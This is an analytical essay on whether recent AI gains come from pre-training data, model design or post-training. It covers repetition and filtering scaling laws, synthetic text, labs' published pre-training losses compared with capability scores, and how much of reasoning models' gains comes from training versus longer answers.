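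Labs are also buying used books. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are bulk-buying old books") reported in July 2026 that single orders ran from 1,000 to a million copies. If each book has 100,000 words, a million books hold about 125 billion tokens, less than 1% of the tokens Qwen2.5 was trained on. That is too few to justify the effort if the labs only wanted a bigger corpus, so they evidently think new, well-written text is more useful than its share of the token count suggests.

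### What repetition costs

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) introduced a formula for what the repeats are worth. If a lab has U distinct tokens and makes R extra passes over them, they count as:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. If R* were 15, for example, training on the same text four times would be worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes would be worth 10.5 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes would be worth more than 16 times as much.

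On this formula repetition can become useless but never harmful, which is too optimistic. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion weights and found that loss eventually rises, because the network starts to memorise its text. They keep the Chinchilla law, count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and add a penalty:

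penalty = P × R × (N / U)

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the network relative to the text. In a more detailed version, each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

They then tested the advice that follows from each formula. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they trained the set-up that each one favours:

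| Formula | Weights | Passes over the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Effective tokens | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Penalty for repetition | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

With the text and compute both fixed, the large network trained for three passes over the text did best. So a lab short of text can still gain a lot from extra compute if it uses that compute to train a larger network rather than to make more passes.

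### Training when compute is plentiful and text is not

Compute for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows about 3%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, therefore asked how low the loss can go with fixed text and unlimited compute. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, making more passes over the text eventually made the models worse, and so did adding parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

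They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling every weight towards zero to discourage memorising. The best setting was up to 30 times the standard one. Loss then fell smoothly as the network grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions lowered the limit to 3.27. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match an averaged group of larger networks.

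Running eight networks for every answer would take a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight into a single network that kept 83% of the benefit. They also found that a group of networks trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text outperformed the ordinary method trained on the full 73 billion.

The fivefold saving was measured on a corpus about 90,000 times smaller than Qwen2.5's, and the projection to larger corpora is an extrapolation. Lovelace and colleagues independently confirm part of the result. In their runs, strong weight decay reduced the penalty for repeating data by about 70%. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) also begins by objecting that existing scaling laws assume abundant text and a single pass over it. All this work treats the shortage of text as a reason to change how labs pre-train, and none of it suggests that additional compute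 has stopped improving pre-training.

### When filtering helps and when it hurts

The usual way to build a better corpus is to throw most of the web away. One widely used public corpus, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add quality to the Chinchilla law as a number Q between 0 and 1:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ)

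In the formula, quality (Q) is 0.9 if 10% of the tokens are corrupt. Lower quality has the same effect as fewer tokens, so a lab can always make up for a worse corpus with a larger one. Subramanyam and colleagues tested this by adding noise to small training sets, but noise is only one narrow aspect of quality. If quality changed only the effective number of tokens, it would hardly matter to a heavily overtrained model, since doubling the effective tokens at 14 trillion lowers the loss by only 0.007. Real filters also change what the text is about, which a single number cannot capture.

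Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) conclude in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that "with enough compute, the best data filter is no data filter". They compared 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. The raw text produced the worst model when compute was low, but it beat all five filtered versions when the network had at least 330 million weights and enough training.

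When the researchers added web pages with the words in random order to the training data, a large enough network performed better than it did without them. Their explanation is that such a page still shows which words occur together, and a big network can learn this without confusing it with normal writing.

Repetition puts strict filters at a large disadvantage in this set-up. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens went over them about 700 times, compared with 15 times for the raw text. The result reflects the value of a larger corpus when there is enough compute to train on the same text many times. It is the best evidence against the view that better corpora always matter more than larger ones.

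Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl archive would start to beat training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, around 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pre-training run. The projection extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, or 1/24,000 of the archive. They also did no post-training, and they scored the models mainly by loss on web and educational text.

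Labs can look for a balance between data quality and quantity. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), training on only the top 1% of documents gave better results early on, but training on the next 9% overtook it as the smaller set ran out. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.80 for the top 1% and 2.33 for the next 9%. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports that a more precise filter can recover good text that most pipelines rank too low. The filter kept about a tenth of a middle tier of web pages, and models trained on that tenth beat models trained on the usual top tier at every compute budget tested, by 13.7% in loss on two coding tests. Filtering the tier below, which many pipelines discard, also produced better coding results than the top tier. Recovering good text from discarded pages makes a corpus both larger and better, so treating size and quality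 as alternatives can be misleading.

### Text that models write

Labs can also have models write new pre-training text, but the best-known worry about this is model collapse. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Rare cases disappeared and the output drifted towards the average. The site also cites Pew research that detected likely AI writing on over a third of the pages published online since ChatGPT came out, so a lab that simply collects more of the recent web will collect a lot of model output. Parker's *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (2026) describes a newer study that also found gradual damage, along with a way to contain it.

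Those experiments concern indiscriminate use of model-written text. A lab that has a model write text can choose the subject, check the answers and mix the result with human writing. Kim and colleagues lowered a network's loss by training a fresh copy of it on the output of a teacher that was no larger. Training on model-written text therefore does not necessarily do damage, at least for one generation.

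Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats synthetic data and distillation as the strongest reason to think that data explains most efficiency gains. Its example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI also points out that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress, so synthetic data cannot be the whole explanation.

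In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic text had reliably helped only in narrow areas such as mathematics and code. Nvidia's experiment with reasoning data in pre-training, described in the previous section, fits that pattern. It is still unclear whether synthetic text can replace another ten trillion tokens of varied human writing. Mohri and colleagues do not settle how AI-written pages affect a raw web corpus, because their archive predates 2023 and contains few such pages.

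### What better corpora were worth from 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han tried to measure how much of the progress in public pre-training came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public corpus and one open recipe for the model and its training. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a trained filter.

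They combined old recipes with new corpora and new recipes with old ones, at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For each, they looked for the best balance between the number of weights and the number of training tokens. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss is not comparable across models trained on different text. They calculated how much less compute a newer corpus or recipe needed to match an older one's score.

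| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute efficiency | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Model recipe only | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The corpora improved efficiency 12.0 times and the recipes 3.7 times, a ratio of 3.24. Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding a corpus effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But fully independent gains would multiply to about 44 times, and the joint gain is only about 15 times, so the 12.0 and 3.7 are better read as separate measurements than as shares of a total.

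The result provides almost no evidence for *larger* corpora. At 20 tokens per weight, the biggest budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million weights on 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText had enough text for a single pass. The newer corpora did better because of their content. Size could help only indirectly, by giving the filter more pages to choose from.

Which corpus is better also depends on the test. The Pile, a deliberately varied corpus with medical papers, patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han are not surprised, since the tests consist of questions in ordinary English. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on programming tests.

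They give several reasons to doubt that the ratio holds for large models:

- Small networks have little capacity, so they suffer more from poor text. A large one may do best with everything that is even remotely useful.
- Strict filtering forces a heavily overtrained model to go over the same text dozens of times.
- Much research on model design made large training runs possible at all, by preventing instability and running out of memory. A comparison at equal, small compute gives no credit for that.
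- Most of the corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl, and a lab can improve a selection from a fixed archive only so far.

Mohri and colleagues' experiments support the points about capacity and repetition. Epoch AI's article cites a study in which the advantage of Transformers over an older type of network grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the efficiency gain in that study came from switching to Transformers and from Chinchilla's rebalancing of weights and tokens. Patel and Han's comparison leaves out both, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and they rebalanced every recipe. Their estimate of 3.7 is fair for the later refinements but too low for all progress in model design.

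Practitioners have reached similar conclusions about data from experience. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, argues that better data improves models far more than most changes to their design. It makes exceptions for RLVR and mid-training, but says both depend vitally on their datasets. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but is not convinced that the numbers support it.

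### Magic's claim of a tenfold gain

A company report suggests that pre-training still has a lot of room for improvement. Magic, which is building coding models, announced in September 2026 that its recipe was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of leading open-weight base models. According to *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million.

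Magic measured loss per byte on text that it had kept out of training, including private code, recent research papers and worked mathematics. The advantage varied a good deal:

| Held-out text | Against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 times | 47 times |
| Research papers | 45 times | 35 times |
| Worked mathematics | 127 times | 15 times |

Magic has an obvious interest in these numbers, since it is selling its ability to compete with much richer labs. It did remove passages that overlapped with its training data, and it had another company, Fireworks, check the scores of the open models, but not those of its own model.

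The comparison also favours Magic for reasons other than a better recipe. Magic focuses on programming and AI research and gives low priority to subjects such as local news, whereas DeepSeek's model is meant for general use. DeepSeek also trains on more tokens per weight than would minimise training compute. Mohri and colleagues take 600 tokens per weight from DeepSeek V4 as a typical ratio, and by the corrected Chinchilla formula, that ratio alone raises the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 2.8. If Magic trained closer to the optimum, part of its lead comes from accepting a model that costs more to run.

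Even a much smaller gain would matter here, because Magic did not get it from a larger corpus. The company credits tens of changes to the network, the optimiser, the training objective and the selection of data, whose gains multiply. It does not say how much each change contributed, so it is unclear from the report whether better data or better model design contributed more.

### Size without quality

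The evidence suggests only that enlarging a corpus without regard to quality brings little gain at today's ratio of compute to text. Adding ordinary web pages to a corpus of 14 trillion tokens, with the network unchanged, should lower the loss very little. None of the experiments showed that more good text had become worthless, and several showed that labs can still obtain it by filtering more precisely. If compute keeps growing faster than text, strict filters will start to do more harm than good, and corpus size will matter more again.

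This makes the premise too weak to support the claim. A lab that cannot usefully enlarge its corpus can train a bigger network, use stronger weight decay or improve the text it has, instead of turning to post-training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a similar point about future progress, that training data cannot keep growing but efficiency gains consist in needing less of it. The claim also requires post-training to beat those alternatives, and showing that another ten trillion tokens of average web text would be a poor investment does not show that.

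## What loss and capability scores of frontier models show

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the pre-training loss of their main models, which labs rarely share. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's on 4 December. Comparing these losses with the finished models' capability scores gives the most direct test of where frontier gains came from. If a lab's scores rise while its loss stays the same, something other than better next-token prediction produced the gain.

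### What the two labs measured

Cotra and Denain count 13 OpenAI models in the published series, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on the same held-out sample of its own code. Private code has an advantage over public benchmarks because web training data often includes benchmark questions or close variants of them. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, reports that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4.5 on its internal code for this reason and kept that code out of the training data.

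机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic, in a rare move, publishes its loss curve"), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the values from both labs' charts. GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's code, so its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Ordinary text has a loss of roughly 3 bits per token, which is equivalent to a choice among eight.

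Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for an internal model. They are lower than OpenAI's because Anthropic tests on different code and scores it with its own software, so they don't show that Claude predicts text better than GPT. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, says that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. But if one lab's code is twice as hard to predict, the same proportional improvement gives a slope twice as steep, so it is safer to compare each lab's recent slope with its own earlier one.

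A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can also distort a curve. Suppose a model's total negative log-probability for a file is 900 and the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, so the loss per token is 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, the loss rises to 1.00 even though the model predicts the file equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens, so without a correction the curve would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Comparisons between later models that share a tokenizer would be unaffected.

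Kaplan adds that a lab can make a base model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product. For example, it could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pre-training, or train on additional objectives. Kaplan is worried about labs gaming a future limit on loss, but a lab that made these changes for ordinary technical reasons would distort its curve too.

The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as publicly available, so comparisons between the labs favour Claude. Anthropic also used 25 evaluations to score earlier models but only 11 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, and the scores of older models shifted slightly as a result. Differences of a point or two therefore mean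 little.

### Higher scores at the same loss

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. o3 scores 6.5 points higher than o1, with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 predicts code clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan uses this last comparison to argue against limiting AI development by loss alone, since such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

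The gap between o1 and o3 on Epoch AI's public index is too large to be noise, since their 90% intervals do not overlap. The 2.9-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.6 Sonnet is less certain. The next gain, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 7.6 points, and that model was Anthropic's first that could reason at length before answering.

GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, which is consistent with Kourabi and Patel's report that OpenAI kept reusing GPT-4o's base model. The loss of o3 is slightly lower, so OpenAI may have trained the old base model a little further or used a new one of about the same quality. The GPT-5 series also fits the report, since Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Equal loss alone doesn't prove that two models share a base, but whether or not they do, a change of 0.002 in loss is very unlikely to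 explain a gain of 22 points.

OpenAI's models cover three of the four combinations needed to show how pre-training and post-training interact. GPT-4o has the older base model and no large-scale reasoning training, o3 has roughly the same base with reasoning training, and GPT-4.5 has a better base without it. The better base added 10 points and the reasoning training added 22. The fourth combination would be GPT-4.5's base model with o3's training. It would score 159 if the two gains simply added up, and higher if a stronger base gains more from reinforcement learning, as in the chess experiments. GPT-5.5 is the closest model to this combination, because Mowshowitz puts its loss close to GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI had another year to improve its post-training before GPT-5.5.

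The reasoning training probably also took far less compute than scaling up pre-training, since o1's used only a small fraction of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, while GPT-4.5 needed a much larger pre-training run. Together, the scores and the difference in compute are the best public evidence that post-training was the main source of gains in those years.

### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

OpenAI then released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judges it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute, although each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before it. Epoch AI thinks this happened because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, at a time when new techniques could replace roughly 90% of the pre-training compute. It expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again.

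GPT-5 is evidence against the view that capability simply follows pre-training compute. It is much weaker evidence about corpus size, because a lab can train a smaller network on more text with the same compute. OpenAI may well have trained GPT-5's base model on a larger corpus than GPT-4's.

### One speed-up in each lab

If post-training drove the gains, capability should have started to rise faster when labs scaled it up. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. By this comparison, reasoning training accounts for more than half of the recent pace. But the baseline is imperfect, because labs were putting their best efforts into reasoning models by then.

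The acceleration coincides only roughly with the arrival of reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and estimates it at 90%. Epoch AI also cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon measured by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. The April date could easily be off by a few months because it is estimated from a small number of noisy scores. Alternatively, something before reasoning models may have already begun to speed up progress.

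nostalgebraist separates the trend by lab and finds a clearer pattern. Only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, to about twice their earlier rate, and they then led the field for long enough that OpenAI's trend and the frontier's were nearly the same. Anthropic's models show no break in that year. They sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and caught up.

Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist objects that nobody explained OpenAI's earlier speed-up that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The frontier's pace has also not doubled twice, which would make it four times as fast as before. Each lab sped up once, so the simplest explanation is that each sped up when it scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic did later than OpenAI.

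Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if Anthropic's reinforcement learning stayed fairly small until late that year. Pre-training a larger base model may also account for part of Anthropic's apparent speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of AECI scores for Anthropic's largest models, first the Opus family and then the larger Mythos. A single jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the scores quite well. METR had argued only that a jump without any later acceleration does not fit.

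### OpenAI's loss begins to fall quickly

From 2022 until early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year. Cotra and Denain place a break in February 2026, after which it fell by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. METR's fits put the speedup at roughly four to ten times. OpenAI's best public model in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. A drop of that size would take six and a half years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one. METR's fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model that has already reached 0.732.

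Some of the contrast comes from which models OpenAI chose to build. It reached a loss of 0.876 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, then went back to smaller base models with higher loss. Measured directly from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or about 0.066 a year, which is three times the old pace rather than seven times. OpenAI's pre-training probably improved more steadily than its main products did, and many of the improvements reached users at once.

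gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more detailed version of this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a base model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs and applied two years of accumulated improvements. It then used the chips it had gathered in the meantime for one or more larger runs. There were five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four, so the dates are at least possible. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to beat it, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

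Anthropic's loss curve supports gw's explanation. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, its best released model, it fell from 0.250 to 0.237 in about seven months, or 0.022 a year, which is hardly any faster. With unreleased models included, it reached 0.225 by November, roughly double the earlier pace. A general breakthrough in pre-training should have sped up both labs, whereas a backlog at OpenAI would cause a sharp break in the trend only there. This comparison covers only a few models, though, and Anthropic may have found some of the same improvements earlier.

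If a backlog caused the break, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again. However, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as early as 2027, and he expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

### What Claude gained in 2026

Anthropic's scores make it possible to compare gains at constant loss with gains as loss fell.

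| Model (2026) | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1, August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5, September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2, autumn | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude gained 9.5 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, while its loss fell by 0.013. It had gained 10.5 points from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet with no fall in loss. Lower loss accompanied the 2026 gains but did not account for all of them. Almost half of the Fable gain, 4.7 points, came between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, whose losses differ by only 0.002.

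The internal models show a similar pattern. The one from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. Its loss was 0.010 lower than that of Fable 5.1, which came out the same month, but it scored only 1.2 points higher. One possible reason is that Anthropic had not finished post-training it. A better base model may need months of further work before it scores higher on benchmarks.

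By a rough calculation, improvements unrelated to loss may account for 40% to 70% of the recent gain in the score of Anthropic's best model. That score rose by 16.4 points between June and November, from Fable 5 to the last internal model. The Sonnet models had gained 10.5 points in eight months at constant loss, a rate that would produce about 6.6 points in five months, or 40% of the total. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 after two months, at almost constant loss. That rate would produce nearly 12 points in five months, or about 70%. Both estimates assume that gains from lower loss and gains from other improvements are additive.

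Anthropic also appears to have reused a base model in 2026, as OpenAI did earlier. Mythos Preview, from April, has exactly the same loss as Fable 5. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compares the last internal model's jump over Fable 5.2 to the jump from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. A commenter there concludes from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pre-training run. Another commenter notes that Epoch AI's public index puts Fable 5.2 at 173, six points below its AECI score, so the size of recent gains depends somewhat on the index used.

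Open-weight models allow a proper statistical test, because anyone can measure their loss on the same text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights, and fitted this equation:

ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the gain at equal loss was 52% of the total, with an interval from 35% to 75%. That interval covers most of the interval for Claude.

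The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. But c includes the effect of everything that improved over time without lowering the loss. This covers better post-training, longer answers, and distillation from closed models, which open-weight developers use heavily. Developers who train better base models may also be better at post-training, in which case b includes some of the gains that belong in c.

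### Why capability did not speed up as much as loss

A sevenfold acceleration in loss should appear in OpenAI's capability scores. METR looked for a matching break in two indices, the ECI and its own MCI, and found none. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) uses the MCI to track abilities that matter for AI research and warns that these are becoming harder to measure.

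OpenAI's AECI scores show roughly how large the discrepancy is. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, five times as much, which at the same rate should have added about 50 points even without any progress in post-training. The score rose by 27.4 points. Either lower loss contributed much less in 2026 than the earlier pair suggests, or the two measures stopped tracking the same thing.

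Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI tests on code, and recent models have probably seen a larger share of code in pre-training than older ones. Training on a larger share of code will lower a model's loss on code, perhaps sharply, without improving the model as much on everything else. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI admits it used little held-out data.

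Ivanov got much the same results with loss computed on code, web pages or a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training text, so for open-weight models code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general. But OpenAI could still have changed its own data mixture at the start of 2026. It could settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

If Ord is right, the break would still be a kind of gain from pre-training data. It would come from choosing different text rather than adding more, and it would benefit programming more than other work.

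On 5 December METR proposed a different explanation, in a research note reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, summarises the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while the indices do not. The indices reflect such differences because a reasoning model can write long working before it answers a benchmark question. Pachocki notes that reasoning step by step does not lower loss, so loss cannot reflect them.

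On METR's hypothesis, the indices may have grown steadily even though the source of the growth changed. Labs could have gained mainly from better use of long reasoning in 2024 and 2025, then mainly from better base models in 2026. If the first kind of gain slowed as the second sped up, the total would rise at a fairly constant rate. The claim that post-training drives frontier progress would then fit 2024 and 2025 much better than 2026. Testing the hypothesis would require scores for the same models at several output lengths.

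The indices may also miss some of what the new base models can do. Few benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the best models, and the ECI's statistical method determines the gaps between top scores. Pachocki prefers loss partly because it does not saturate as benchmarks do. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, which benchmark averages do not include. However, that model had also been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the example is less helpful for dividing the credit between pre-training and post-training.

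### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Much larger training runs do not seem to be the main reason for falling loss at Anthropic, though they could be at other labs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that people overestimate the compute behind its models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

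That ceiling is only about five times the estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about half of what GPT-4.5 took, if outsiders are right that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. Yet every 2026 Claude model in the table scores more than 30 AECI points above GPT-4.5. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than loss is. Kaplan even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

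McCandlish and Kaplan use these numbers in a policy argument. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, and Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. But a company would gain little by understating its compute here, since the figure supports stricter regulation of its own products.

The compute limit still leaves room for a larger corpus. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, a model with 500 billion active weights could train on 33 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, before it reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic could have used more text, better text or a better network design, and any of these would lower the loss. Kaplan's "better algorithms" may include better data, as estimates of algorithmic progress often do.

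### From equal loss to better data

o1 scores 15.5 points more than GPT-4o at the same loss, so the gain almost certainly came from something after pre-training, but the result doesn't show what. OpenAI gave o1 new tasks to learn from, but it also used much more reinforcement-learning compute and new training methods, and let o1 write longer answers. Any one of these changes could have been decisive, and most would have been of little use alone.

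Equal loss also does not quite prove that gains came from post-training, because a base model can improve in ways that do not show up in its loss on a company's code. In Nvidia's experiment, for instance, some of the benefit of reasoning data appeared only after fine-tuning. A lab that added worked mathematics late in pre-training might see the same effect, with no change in its loss on code. GPT-4o and o1 probably share a base model, so mid-training of this kind is the main alternative explanation for o1's gains. Anthropic could have changed more than this between the three Sonnet models.

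A direct test of the claim about data would change only the tasks and hold the base model, the training method and the reinforcement-learning compute fixed. A lab could then credit any rise in AECI to the data. Published experiments of this kind use small open models. The labs' curves don't provide such a test, because each new model on them differed from the previous one in several ways.

Calculating "capability per unit" also requires knowing the number of units. AECI measures capability, but neither lab has said how many tasks, examples or hours of expert work went into o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If OpenAI gained its 22 points from a few thousand well-made problems, the data was extraordinarily efficient, but if it used hundreds of thousands of problems and a great deal of compute, the gain would instead be evidence that post-training works at scale.

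Loss fell quickly in 2026, but the labs did not publish the size of their pre-training corpora either, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from more text. Gains from a better base model are evidence against the idea that post-training is now the only important source of progress. They are evidence for the value of larger corpora only if the labs used larger corpora, and if those contributed more than the accompanying changes to the network, the training method and the choice of text.

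## How far post-training gains can be carried

If post-training data is the main source of frontier gains, a lab should be able to keep improving its models by building more tasks and running more reinforcement learning on them. How long this works depends on how quickly the returns from reinforcement learning fall and how much the training costs once it is no longer a small addition to pre-training. Part of the gain so far may come from the much longer answers that reasoning models write, rather than from training, and these answers add to the cost every time the model runs.

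### Training or longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a convenient test case because users can turn off its long reasoning or limit its length. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, compares it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. To estimate the compute-equivalent gain, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the Claude family's pre-training compute and benchmark scores.

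The gain was about 10x with long reasoning turned on, within a range of 1x to 100x, and roughly the square root of that, or about 3x, with it turned off. Ho and Berg therefore credit reasoning training and longer reasoning about equally, at around 3x each.

They point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with long reasoning turned off, so some of the half credited to training in this split comes from longer answers.

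*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) draws on an earlier analysis that corrects for this. Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. Extending that line back to the older model's token count estimates the score Claude 3.7 Sonnet would get if its answers were as long as the older model's. Any improvement over the older model at that length comes from training, and the rest comes from writing longer answers.

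| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

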